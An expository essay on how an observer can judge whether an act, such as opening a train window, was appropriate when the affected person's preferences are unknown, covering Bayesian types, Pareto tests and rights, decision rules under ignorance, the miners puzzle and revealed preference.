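# Judging whether behaviour is appropriate when preferences are unknown

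## The judgement and the information it lacks

People often have to judge whether someone behaved acceptably towards someone else without knowing what either of them wanted. When a guest finishes the last of a dish, or a neighbour mows a shared lawn early on a Sunday, whether the act was considerate or rude can depend on wishes that nobody has voiced. Ethics, decision theory, the psychology of moral judgement and game theory (the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do) all deal with parts of this problem. Together they offer several ways to reach a verdict without knowing those wishes.

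Three strangers share a train compartment. One of them, the actor, opens the window, and the air blows on the passenger opposite, the affected person. The third, the observer, sits out of the draught, gains and loses nothing, and judges whether opening the window was acceptable. Fresh air is worth 2 to the actor. The affected person gains 1 if they like fresh air and loses 6 if they mind draughts. If the window stays closed, both get 0. The observer cannot tell whether the affected person minds draughts, and puts the probability that they do at 0.4.

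| | Actor | Affected person, if they like fresh air | Affected person, if they mind draughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window open | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| Window closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observer's probability | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

So the observer thinks the open window more likely than not suits everybody. But if it does not, the affected person loses six times what they would otherwise have gained.

### What the numbers stand for

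A preference is a person's ranking of the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another. A utility is a number assigned to an outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the ranking matters, any numbers in the right order will do, so −1 would describe a passenger's dislike of draughts just as well as −6.

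The size of the number is meaningful only if the observer knows how strongly the passenger prefers one thing to another. The usual way to measure this, which Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in the 1940s, uses choices involving gambles. Suppose the passenger who minds draughts values a free cup of tea at 2 and the draught at −6. That passenger should then be indifferent between a closed window with no tea and a gamble with a ¾ chance of tea and a ¼ chance of the draught, since ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 6 = 0. Such choices fix the spacing of one person's utilities, but they do not establish that one unit for the actor equals one unit for the affected person. The train example assumes that the units are equal, as does any claim that the passenger loses more from the draught than the actor gains.

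Game theorists often use "payoff" to mean utility. Experimental economists also speak of a material payoff, which is the money or goods a person receives, leaving aside any concern for others or for norms. The figures for the compartment are similar to material payoffs, although no money changes hands. They measure each passenger's bodily comfort and leave out courtesy, embarrassment and respect for custom.

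Customs involve two kinds of norm. An injunctive norm is a shared belief about what one ought to do in a situation, while a descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against inferring injunctive norms from descriptive ones. For example, nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, and the habit is not a shared rule like a rule of fairness.

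### Types of passenger

A game has incomplete information when some players do not know the others' utilities or some other basic fact about the game. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguished three sources of such ignorance. Players may not know what physical result an action will have (whether opening this window lets in a breath of air or a gale), how much somebody values that result, or which actions somebody has available (whether the other passenger is free to change seats). Harsanyi showed that all three reduce to ignorance about payoffs. For example, one can treat an unavailable action as one with a payoff so low that nobody would take it. The train example involves only ignorance about how a person values the result.

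Harsanyi thought an infinite regress had held the theory back. The actor's choice depends on what the actor believes about the other passenger's wishes. The other passenger's choice to protest or keep quiet depends on what they believe about the actor's wishes, and on what they think the actor believes about theirs. These beliefs about beliefs continue without end. Harsanyi avoided this by imagining a lottery before the game begins. It draws each player from a population of possible people, or "types", each with their own utilities and beliefs. All the players know the odds, but each learns only their own type. They are then uncertain about a draw that has already taken place, as card players are about one another's hands, and the standard tools of game theory apply.

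In the compartment example, the affected passenger comes from an imaginary population in which 60 in every 100 passengers like fresh air and 40 mind draughts. The observer therefore starts with a probability of 0.4 that this passenger minds draughts. This is a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence arrives. If the passenger then turns up their collar, the observer can revise the prior to a posterior, the probability after the evidence.

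An observer needs some basis for the prior. In *Computing Social Behaviours Using Agent Models*, Felli, Miller and colleagues (2015) wanted software agents to work out what is socially acceptable from their own limited viewpoint rather than an all-knowing one. They gave the agents two ways of reasoning about another mind. An agent can apply a stereotype, or it can reason empathetically, by putting itself in the other's place and reasoning as the other would. A human observer might reach a prior of 0.4 either way, from a general idea of what elderly passengers in scarves are like or by imagining sitting in that seat. The two methods can give different figures, and an observer who enjoys the cold may well imagine a passenger who enjoys it too.

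Harsanyi's basic model gives all the players the same starting odds. The Brown University lecture notes *Bayesian Games* call this a strong assumption, because it means that people's beliefs can differ only if they have had different information. The model therefore doesn't cover two observers who start from 0.4 and 0.1 merely out of habit, though Harsanyi did extend the theory to players whose beliefs are inconsistent in this way. An observer also has less to go on than any player, since each player knows at least their own type and the observer knows nobody's.

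### What is missing

The table shows that the observer doesn't know what the affected person wants. A single probability understates even this gap. In *Constructive Conflict*, the management theorist Mary Parker Follett (1925) described a disagreement she had with another reader over a window in one of the smaller rooms of the Harvard Library. The other reader wanted it open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting, and both were content. Follett only wanted to keep the north wind from blowing directly on her, and the other reader wanted more air. A bystander who had heard the two requests would have wrongly concluded that their preferences conflicted.

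Bargaining makes the problem worse, because what people ask for is evidence about their preferences that they have shaped for a purpose. Follett recalled a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women earned about eight or nine dollars a week and their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could seriously expect such a large rise at once, so the employers learned nothing about what the women thought they ought to have.

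There may also be no preference to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, a person's ranking can be incomplete because they have not yet thought about the matter, because the ranking could settle in more than one way, or because they cannot compare the considerations. A passenger who dislikes both stuffiness and cold may have no preference until somebody asks. Types with definite utilities leave out this possibility, so the figure of 0.4 describes an observer who assumes the passenger has a ranking but is unsure which one.

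The observer does not know what the actor wanted either. In the table, the actor gains 2 in comfort, which is compatible with several aims that the observer cannot tell apart from the corner seat. The actor may have wanted air and not thought about the other passenger. They may have noticed that the passenger opposite looked flushed and opened the window as a kindness. Or they may have hoped to have the compartment to themselves by making the others cold enough to leave.

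The judgement also depends on the standard that the group applies. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats appropriateness as a group's shared understanding, partly formal and partly informal, of what people may and may not do. In this account, patterns of approval and disapproval across the whole group maintain the norms that determine what is appropriate among strangers. Among friends and relatives, what is appropriate depends on their history with each other, as when two friends take turns to pay for dinner. An observer who took the two passengers for strangers would be applying the wrong standard if the two were married and had settled the question of windows years ago.

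Even members of a group can be wrong about what the others accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms cites a survey in which all the landlords interviewed said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. An observer who had asked those landlords about the local standard would have been misled, even though they answered honestly.

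### Three verdicts on one window

"Was that all right?" can mean several things, and the missing facts do not bear equally on all of them.

The question may be whether the behaviour was rational given the actor's own preferences and beliefs. If the actor cares only about comfort, it was, since 2 is more than 0, and the observer can say so without knowing anything about the passenger opposite. If the actor also cares about following norms, the calculation changes. Economists now commonly model people as weighing what they gain against what they ought to do, and in such a model someone who sits in a stuffy compartment out of politeness is not irrational.

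The question may instead be whether opening the window was good for those affected. The answer then depends on the other passenger's unknown preference. If they like fresh air, both passengers gain, for a total of 3. If they mind draughts, the total is −4.

Knowing the preference would settle this only on some views of what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences compares the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants with two rivals, one based on material conditions and the other on states of mind such as happiness. People can want things because they are misinformed, or for somebody else's sake. A passenger who hates draughts might still prefer the window open because the actor looks ill. Opening it would then satisfy the passenger's preference but give them a stiff neck. A common solution is to count only the preferences a person would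 have after calm and fully informed reflection, but there seems to be no easy way to find out what those would be. The train figures count only comfort, which avoids the issue.

The observer may instead be asking whether the act was appropriate, that is, acceptable by a standard the observer expects others to share. If the custom on this line is to ask before touching the window, an actor who did not ask behaved inappropriately, even if the other passenger turns out to love the air. An actor in the window seat behaved appropriately if the custom lets whoever sits there decide, even if the passenger opposite shivers for the rest of the journey. Calling an act appropriate does not settle whether the custom is good. Leibo and colleagues point out that shared standards can sustain bad behaviour as well as good.

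These verdicts are easy to confuse. An observer who sees the passenger shiver learns something about harm, though perhaps less than it seems, since how strongly people show discomfort varies with temperament. Whether the actor was rude is a separate question. Harm would more or less imply rudeness if the custom were "do not open the window on someone who minds", and a great many customs have that form. The observer cannot apply such a custom without knowing the passenger's preference.

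### When the standard itself depends on preferences

This difficulty arises for any theory that derives appropriateness from preferences. *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2021) ranks outcomes by how little dissatisfaction they cause among everyone concerned, given what each person could have had instead. The open window ranks highest if the passenger likes fresh air, and the closed window ranks highest if the passenger minds draughts, but the observer does not know which preference the passenger has.

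Kimbrough and Vostroknutov acknowledge that the power of empathy they assume is implausible, since it requires complete knowledge of other people's utility functions. Where people lack that knowledge, they write, "we often incorrectly judge the actions of others", and attempts to do good fail in ways that lead others to misread the good intentions. Both mistakes can happen at once in the compartment. An actor opens the window as a favour, thinking the passenger opposite is too hot, but the passenger dislikes draughts. The observer sees the passenger's discomfort, assumes the actor foresaw it, and attributes the act to selfishness.

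How much this concession matters depends on where one applies the theory. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov built it for laboratory games in which strangers divide sums of money that everybody can see. Much of the missing knowledge can be assumed in that setting. As Harsanyi noted, when outcomes are amounts of money, one can usually assume that each person prefers more to less and that everyone knows this, even if nobody knows how much risk another person would take for a larger sum. An observer of such a game is at worst unsure how strong the players' preferences are. In the train compartment, the observer does not know whether the open window is a benefit or a harm, and refining the scale would not resolve this.

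Members of a group will share a standard computed from preferences only if they assume the same preferences. If two observers accept the theory in full, but one is sure the passenger likes air and the other is sure they do not, they will reach opposite norms for the same window, and each will believe that anyone sensible would agree. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov note that people also disagree about whose dissatisfaction counts, and how much, which better knowledge of preferences would not resolve. In their example, the verdict on eating meat depends on whether animals' dissatisfaction is counted.

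An observer who does not know the passenger's preference can use a decision rule that covers every preference the passenger might have. The observer may also be able to infer what the passenger and the actor each wanted from how they behaved. Individual wishes can be replaced with a norm that researchers have measured or computed from the payoffs, or with the agreement the two passengers would have reached if they had discussed it. Somebody in the compartment can also ask what the passenger prefers.

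## Decision rules that cover every preference the person might have

The observer in the train compartment knows how much each kind of passenger values the open window, but not which kind is sitting opposite. One response is to look for a verdict that is defensible whichever kind the passenger is. Some rules for finding one don't require probabilities, and the simplest of these also don't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

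### Tests that need no probabilities

An act passes the simplest test if it leaves nobody worse off under any preference they might hold. An actor who feels cold and puts on a sweater passes. An act fails outright if some alternative would have been better for everyone under all of those preferences. Suppose the actor noisily forces a window down when releasing a catch would have let it slide quietly. The passengers would have preferred less noise whether they like fresh air or hate draughts, and so would the actor.

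Economists call such comparisons Pareto tests, and decision theorists use the term dominance. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) lists dominance conditions of several strengths among those a sensible rule might satisfy. Under the weakest, a rule that accepts one option must also accept any other that is at least as good in every possible case. Hardly anyone disputes this condition, but it settles very few choices.

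The rule does not settle whether to open the window. Opening it does not pass, because that would harm a passenger who minds draughts. It does not fail either, because keeping the window closed would leave the actor worse off by 2 whoever sits opposite, and so would not be better for everyone. The 0.4 probability that the passenger minds draughts does not affect this result, and opening the window still would not pass if only one passenger in a million minded them.

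The pass test also favours the status quo. If the window had been open when the three strangers sat down, closing it would have taken 2 from the actor and would not have passed. So the test allows leaving the window as it is, whether open or closed, but not moving it.

Both tests depend on which preferences the observer considers possible. The example has two types of passenger. If the observer also allows for a passenger who cannot bear the sight of sweaters, putting one on no longer passes, and if the observer allows for one who enjoys the shriek of metal, the clumsy actor no longer fails. An observer who considers every conceivable preference possible cannot reach a verdict on any act that somebody might notice.

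### Permitted moves

One way out is to exclude some preferences from the decision. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that this conflicts with the Pareto test. One of Sen's examples of a private matter is whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which society should leave to you even if most of your neighbours have strong views about it. Sen formally defines a right as a constraint on outcomes. If two outcomes differ only in a matter private to you, and you prefer one of them, society must not choose the other while your preferred one is available.

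*Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) retells an example in which individual rights conflict with the Pareto test. There is one copy of a book and two possible readers. The enthusiast would most like the critic to read it, would next like to read it, and would least like it to go unread. The critic would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than leave it to the enthusiast. Each has the right to decide whether to read it themselves. The enthusiast prefers reading the book to its going unread, which rules out nobody reading it. The critic prefers leaving it unread to reading it, which rules out the critic reading it. So the enthusiast reads it, which fails the Pareto test because both would have preferred the critic to read it.

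*Universal domain* is the requirement that a procedure work for every combination of preferences people might have. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes the paradox as an inconsistency between this requirement, freedom and the Pareto principle. An observer who wants a verdict that covers every preference is imposing the same requirement.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argued that Sen had described rights wrongly, and they used people who do not know each other's preferences to show it. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each may wear either. One mostly wants the shirts to match and the other wants them to differ. Their rankings, best first, are these, with the first person's colour given first:

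| Rank | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white, white | white, blue |
| 2 | blue, blue | blue, white |
| 3 | white, blue | white, white |
| 4 | blue, white | blue, blue |

Two people who know nothing about each other's wishes each choose the shirt, white or blue, whose worst result is least bad. Both choose white, because blue risks the outcome they each rank last. But the second person would have preferred to wear blue while the other wore white. On Sen's definition, the result can breach the second person's right, since these two outcomes differ only in that person's shirt, even though the second person chose freely and nobody interfered.

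On the alternative account, a right is a list of moves, and an act is permitted if it is on the actor's list. A game form sets out the moves each person may make and the outcome of each combination, without including anyone's preferences. Where custom leaves the window to whoever sits beside it, the observer does not need to estimate whether the passenger opposite minds. Similarly, if both people in the shirt example had instead aimed for their best possible result, they would have worn white and blue, and their rights would have been respected just as fully.

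Someone still has to draw up the list of permitted actions. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) illustrates this with a smoker and a non-smoker who share a railway compartment. The railway company can let the smoker smoke freely, leaving the non-smoker to stay or go, or it can require the non-smoker's permission. The smoker wants to smoke, preferably alone. The non-smoker would most like to sit in clean air, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. Under the first rule, the smoker lights up and the non-smoker leaves. Under the second, the non-smoker refuses permission and nobody smokes. The passengers and their preferences are the same in both cases, but smoking without permission is allowed only under the first rule.

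Suzumura and Yoshihara quote Sen's 1992 objection that one should not be too impressed by the form of game forms, because everything depends on how society decides which moves to admit. They reply with a two-stage procedure. People first debate and vote on the rules, drawing on their judgements about both fair procedure and results, and the train company announces the winning rule. The passengers then act on their own wishes within that rule. The mathematical task is to find conditions under which one set of rules can serve whatever those wishes turn out to be. The passengers' preferences still matter, but the rule-makers have to consider every sort of passenger the train may carry instead of guessing about one.

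Even with a complete list of acts, judging behaviour can also require knowing preferences and motives. Pattanaik and Xu point out that an employer may dismiss a worker for laziness but not for being a Muslim. The physical act is the same in both cases, so a list of physical acts can't distinguish them. They also imagine a woman who stays at home although the law has just allowed her to go out unescorted. Her husband would punish her if she did. If she would have gone out but for the threat, he has violated her right. If she would have stayed at home anyway, they think it implausible that he has actually violated it, although the threat makes them uneasy. An observer who sees only that she stays at home can't tell whether he has violated her right without knowing what she wanted.

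A list of permitted moves works best where the custom is clear and the motive doesn't matter. But the observer may well not know of any custom about train windows, and would then need another rule to weigh the actor's gain against the harm the passenger might suffer.

### Three rules for the open window

Suppose the observer adds up the two passengers' comfort, giving each equal weight. Opening the window then totals 3 if the other passenger likes fresh air and −4 if they mind draughts, while keeping it closed totals 0. Three well-known rules use these totals differently.

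The expected-value rule multiplies each total by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the passenger minds draughts, the expected total from opening is

3(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 3 − 7*p*.

This is above 0, the value of the closed window, when *p* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. The observer's estimate of 0.4 gives a value of 0.2, so opening the window was only just acceptable. Seeing the person shiver or raise their collar could easily push *p* past the threshold.

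Maximin compares the worst cases. The worst total from opening the window is −4 and the worst from keeping it closed is 0, so it should stay closed.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far the total falls below the best one could have achieved. If the window is open and the passenger minds draughts, the regret is 4. If the window is closed and the passenger likes air, the regret is 3. Since 3 is smaller than 4, the window should again stay closed.

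| | Total if they like air | Total if they mind draughts | Expected total at *p* = 0.4 | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window open | 3 | −4 | 0.2 | −4 | 4 |
| Window closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The rules disagree partly because only the expected-value rule uses *p*. An observer who applied maximin or minimax regret would keep the window closed even if *p* were one in a thousand, although opening it would then have an expected total of almost 3. In *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, Stewart (2021) adapts an extreme example of the same fault in maximin from Luce and Raiffa. One option yields a ten-millionth of a unit in the first of a hundred possible states and 10⁶⁰ units in each of the others. Maximin rejects it in favour of an option that yields a millionth of a unit in every state.

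One defence of maximin is that an observer may have no probabilities worth using. *On Measuring Welfare 'Behind a Veil of Ignorance'* derives a maximin rule for incomes by having each member of society stand for one possible utility function and letting any member veto a distribution. In the compartment, this would let the passenger who minds draughts block the open window, however unlikely that passenger was. That suits an observer who thinks people should not be overridden just because few share their preference. Maximin also needs less measurement. Maskin shows that one can justify it without assuming that utilities come from choices among gambles, so it can work with only a ranking of the combined outcomes, while an expected total also needs the distances between them.

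What maximin recommends can change because of things that have nothing to do with the act. Suppose the railway gives every passenger who minds draughts a hot drink worth 5, whether the window is open or closed. For such a passenger, the total rises from −4 to 1 with the window open and from 0 to 5 with it closed. The worst total from opening is now 1, while the worst from keeping it closed is still 0, for a passenger who likes air and gets no drink. Maximin now favours opening, even though the drink doesn't change how the window affects anyone. The expected-value rule and minimax regret give the same recommendations with or without the drink.

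Minimax regret has a different weakness. An option that nobody takes can change which of the others is best. Suppose the actor could also have opened the corridor door and sent a gale through the compartment, for a total of 8 if the passenger likes air and −10 if not. Even if the actor leaves the door shut, the best possible total with a passenger who likes air rises to 8. The largest regret is now 8 for a closed window, 5 for an open window and 10 for the gale, so the open window becomes the best choice. This violates a condition on Maskin's list, that an option chosen from a large set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it.

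An observer with no idea of *p* might treat the two types as equally likely, which is the principle of insufficient reason. The expected total is then 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the window should stay closed. But the observer could just as well list three types: those who love air, those who quite like it, and those who mind draughts. If the total is 3 for both sorts of air-lover, treating the three types as equally likely gives (3 + 3 − 4) / 3, or about 0.67, so opening the window is acceptable. The verdict changes even though the observer has learned nothing new and has only divided the passengers into finer types.

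Maskin sets out the conditions behind several of these rules, which show why every rule has some drawback. One condition is that splitting a possibility into several that lead to the same results should make no difference. Maskin thinks this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that if a rule meets this condition, chooses consistently from larger and smaller sets, ignores labels and respects dominance, it can depend only on the best and worst results of each option. Maximin is such a rule, and it uses only the worst result. Minimax regret can take other results into account because it doesn't choose consistently from larger and smaller sets, and the principle of insufficient reason can do so because splitting a possibility can change its choice.

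Hurwicz's own rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst results, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the best and 1 − α on the worst. For the open window this gives 3α − 4(1 − α), which is positive only if α is above 4/7. Someone who applies the rule will therefore approve of opening the window only if they are at least slightly more hopeful than not, but the rule doesn't specify how hopeful they should be.

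An observer may also be confident only that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The expected total from opening the window then ranges from 1.6 down to −1.2. Stewart reviews several rules for such cases. A cautious observer compares the lowest expected totals and keeps the window closed, while an optimistic one compares the highest and opens it. More permissive rules allow any option that does best for at least one probability in the range, so here they allow both. All of these rules agree if the whole range lies on one side of 3/7. If *p* is between 0.1 and 0.4, for example, opening has a positive expected total throughout, so it is the choice under every rule. The observer therefore often needs to know only which side of 3/7 the probability lies on.

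### Weighing one passenger against the other

All three verdicts treat one unit of the actor's comfort as equal to one unit of the other passenger's. Sen's *Equality of What?* describes an interpretation on which giving everyone's marginal utility the same importance treats everyone's interests equally. But this assumes that the units are the same size, which choices among gambles do not establish. A passenger's preferences are the same whether we write their results as 1 and −6 or as 2 and −12. With the second pair, the expected total from opening is 4 − 14*p*, and the threshold falls from 3/7 to 2/7, so opening becomes unacceptable at *p* = 0.4.

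Harsanyi used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk to derive a measure of social welfare that adds individual utilities, and claimed that this gave the old utilitarian practice of adding them a modern basis. Mongin and Pivato (2018) report that Sen and others disputed that this sum was really utilitarian, for technical reasons connected with that theory. Roughly, a number that describes how someone chooses between gambles need not measure how well off they are, so adding such numbers need not add welfare.

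An observer may also weight the passengers unequally on purpose. The actor chose the draught, while the passenger opposite would merely have to sit in it, and many people think that a harm imposed on someone should count for more than a benefit of the same size. Suppose the observer multiplies the affected person's loss by 1.5 and leaves everything else alone. The loss of 6 then counts as 9, and the total with a draught-hating passenger falls to 2 − 9 = −7. The expected total becomes

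3(1 − *p*) − 7*p* = 3 − 10*p*,

and opening is acceptable only when *p* is below 0.3. At 0.4 it scores −1. A much smaller adjustment would be enough to reverse the original verdict. At *p* = 0.4 the expected total reaches zero when the loss counts for about 1.08 times its face value, so an observer who gives harm even a tenth more weight than benefit will disapprove of the open window.

The rules at the far end count only whoever ends up worse off. Fleurbaey defends a family of criteria that can penalise unequal results, one of which takes the expected value of the smallest utility. With the window open, the affected passenger is the worse off in either case, at 1 or −6, so the expected value is 1 − 7*p*, and opening is acceptable only when *p* is below 1/7. Below that level, the open window has positive expected utility for the affected passenger alone, so giving that passenger's interests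 extra weight cannot make opening it unacceptable. Between 1/7 and 3/7, a range that includes 0.4, the answer depends on how the observer weighs one person against another.

### An act that is best in no possible case

So far the observer has judged two options, each right for one type of passenger. Uncertainty can also favour an option that is right for neither type. The standard example is the miners puzzle, which the philosopher Derek Parfit took from Donald Regan and which Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss at length in *Ifs and Oughts*. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and one miner drowns.

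| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All ten live | All ten die |
| Block shaft B | All ten die | All ten live |
| Block neither | Nine live | Nine live |

If the rescuers have no idea which shaft the miners are in, they should block neither. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuers would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of the miners' location for blocking a shaft to save more on average. Maximin also favours blocking neither, and so does minimax regret, since the largest possible regret is one life for blocking neither and ten for blocking a shaft. Yet whichever shaft the miners are in, blocking it would have saved all ten.

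The puzzle is an argument that seems to prove the opposite. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Philosophers often reply that "ought" has two senses: an objective sense, which concerns what is best given all the facts, and a subjective sense, which concerns what is best given what one knows. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject this reply because it fails to make sense of advice. If an adviser who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers "No, you ought to block A", the adviser is disagreeing with them, not changing the subject. Their more drastic solution is to deny that one can always infer "they ought to block A" from "if the miners are in A, they ought to block A" and "the miners are in A".

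Other treatments define what an agent ought to do in terms of the agent's information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests ranking possible situations by the expected value of what the agent does in them, so that a lucky guess earns no credit. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, builds a formal logic in which an agent ought to do whatever has the highest expected value given the agent's information. The logic assumes that everyone agrees how good each outcome is. That is reasonable when ten lives are at stake, but it would remove most of the difficulty in the window example.

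An observer should judge an actor's decision using the probability that was reasonable for the actor at the time. This may differ from the observer's own probability, and it certainly differs from what everyone knows after the outcome. Suppose the actor opens a window and the passenger opposite starts to cough. A conductor who has known the passenger for years and knows that they hate draughts can rightly say that the window ought to have stayed shut. But the actor had never met the passenger, so did not necessarily behave badly in opening it.

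In the compartment, the equivalent of leaving both shafts open is to lower the window by an inch. Suppose this gives the actor 1.5 and the other passenger 0.5 if they like air or −2 if they mind draughts, for totals of 2 and −0.5. Opening the window fully would be better if the passenger likes air, and keeping it closed would be better if they mind draughts. But at *p* = 0.4, opening it an inch has an expected total of 1, against 0.2 for opening it fully and 0 for keeping it closed, and it has the highest expected total for any *p* between about 0.22 and 0.8. Its largest regret is only 1, so minimax regret now agrees with the expected-value rule. Under maximin, the actor still keeps the window closed, to avoid the possible −0.5. An observer who considered only "open" and "closed" would have blamed or excused the actor for the wrong thing, because the better criticism is that the actor could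 have opened the window less. The actor could also have asked first, though that would have been somewhat awkward.

In 1946 the economist Abba Lerner considered how to share a fixed sum among people when nobody knows how much each of them benefits from money. Suppose two people share £100, and one gets utility equal to the square root of their share, while the other gets twice the square root of theirs. Someone who knew which was which would give £80 to the person who benefits more, for a total utility of about 22.4. Giving the £80 to the other person would yield 17.9, so at even odds the unequal split averages 20.1. An equal split yields 21.2 either way. An observer who sees a stranger split the money equally can therefore approve without knowing anything about the recipients' tastes, although a better-informed person would have split it differently.

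As Stewart explains, Lerner's result relies on the assumptions that each person benefits less from each additional pound and that every matching of people to utilities is equally likely. Critics attacked the second assumption, and the economist Ian Little objected that only complete ignorance can follow from complete ignorance. Sen then proved that the equal split is also the best choice under maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities. Stewart instead represented complete ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities. The equal split remained acceptable under most of the rules he examined, but some also allowed distributions that most people would call very unjust. The fact that an ignorant person could reasonably choose a distribution is therefore weak evidence that it is fair.

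### Reasoning from the actor's own values

All the rules above need at least a list of what the other person might want. In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2017) try to avoid needing such a list. Their method is for software agents that must act without knowing how others will respond. Earlier versions of their approach required guesses about the others' beliefs and values that were hard to justify. They note that agents who assume others are like themselves tend to do badly. In the new method, the agent consults only its own values and lets the probability of the other's response range from 0 to 1.

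The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates this. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent measures payoffs against the 1 it can guarantee by defecting. If it cares only about its own money, cooperating is worth 2 when the other player cooperates and −1 when the other defects, while defecting is worth 4 and 0, so defecting is better whatever the other does.

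Now suppose the agent values the other player's money at half the rate of its own. If *q* is the probability that the other cooperates, then

cooperating is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, and defecting is worth 3.5*q*.

Cooperating and defecting are equally good at *q* = 2/3. Cooperating is better below that value and defecting is better above it. The agent is kinder to a partner who is likely to betray it because cooperating with a defector gives that player a gain of 4 over the baseline, and the agent counts half of that gain. If the agent also cares as much about avoiding the guilt of defecting against someone who cooperated as it does about its own money, cooperating is better at every value of *q*.

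Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn these results into three forms of argument. The strongest is that, given the agent's values, an act is better however likely the other player is to cooperate. A weaker one is that the act is better if that likelihood is above or below some threshold. The weakest is that the act never has a negative expected value, even if another act would have been better. An opponent can challenge the list of values, the weights on them or the likely range of the probability. For example, lowering the weight on the other player's money from a half to a fifth makes defecting better at every probability of cooperation. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the method assumes that the worst one happens whenever the hoped-for one does not.

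The same method works for the window. Suppose the actor values fresh air at 2 and making the passenger shiver at −4. If *p* is the probability that the passenger will shiver, opening the window is worth 2 − 4*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.5. If the actor values the shiver at only −1, opening is better whatever *p* is. Both values are on the actor's scale, so there is no need to convert between the actor's units and the passenger's.

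Atkinson and Bench-Capon tested the method on the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. They chose weights to represent societies that anthropologists had studied. They gave generosity no weight for the Hadza of Tanzania, who share meat widely but often reluctantly. With those weights, the model recommends an equal offer unless the probability that a low offer will be accepted is above 0.4. The most common offer was half the sum in a large Hadza camp, where people rejected 80 per cent of low offers, and a fifth in a small camp, where they rejected 31 per cent. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because Atkinson and Bench-Capon picked the weights themselves, knowing how these societies had played. They say a proper test would measure people's values first and then predict their offers.

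A third party can use the method to show that opening the window made sense given the actor's values, but not that it was appropriate, because the method would also make an actor who cares nothing for other people's comfort look perfectly reasonable. The method also leaves more uncertainty than it first appears to. In both games the only unknown is what the other player will do, whereas the person opening the window doesn't know how the draught will affect the passenger. Even an actor who consults only their own conscience therefore needs some estimate of *p*.

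## Inferring preferences from what people do

The observer put the chance that the passenger opposite minds draughts at 0.4, based on a general impression. The passenger's own behaviour might provide a better estimate. Suppose the observer remembers that when the three strangers boarded, this passenger took a warm seat when an airy one was free.

### Whether choices are consistent

Revealed preference is the economic study of what people's choices show about their preferences. If someone picks A when they could have had B, they reveal that they like A at least as much as B. If they also pick B when they could have had C, they indirectly reveal that they like A at least as much as C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions in such chains. If someone has revealed, directly or indirectly, that they like A at least as much as B, GARP requires that they never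 choose B when they could have had A with some of their budget left over.

Suppose someone divides 60 tokens between themselves and a stranger, two times. The first time, each token they keep earns them 2 points and each token they pass on earns the stranger 1. The second time, each token they keep earns them 1 point and each token they pass on earns the stranger 2.

| | Tokens kept | Tokens passed | Own points | Stranger's points |
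|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Second division | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

In the first division, this person could have taken 50 points and given the stranger 20 for 45 tokens, with 15 left over, but chose to take 20 and give 50. In the second, they could have taken 20 and given 50 for 45 tokens, but chose to take 50 and give 20. If more points are always better, no ranking of outcomes can produce both choices. Choosing 40 points for each side both times would have been consistent.

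The economist Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967. Someone's choices from budgets like these maximise some well-behaved utility function if and only if the choices satisfy GARP. The theorem doesn't identify a single function, and many usually fit.

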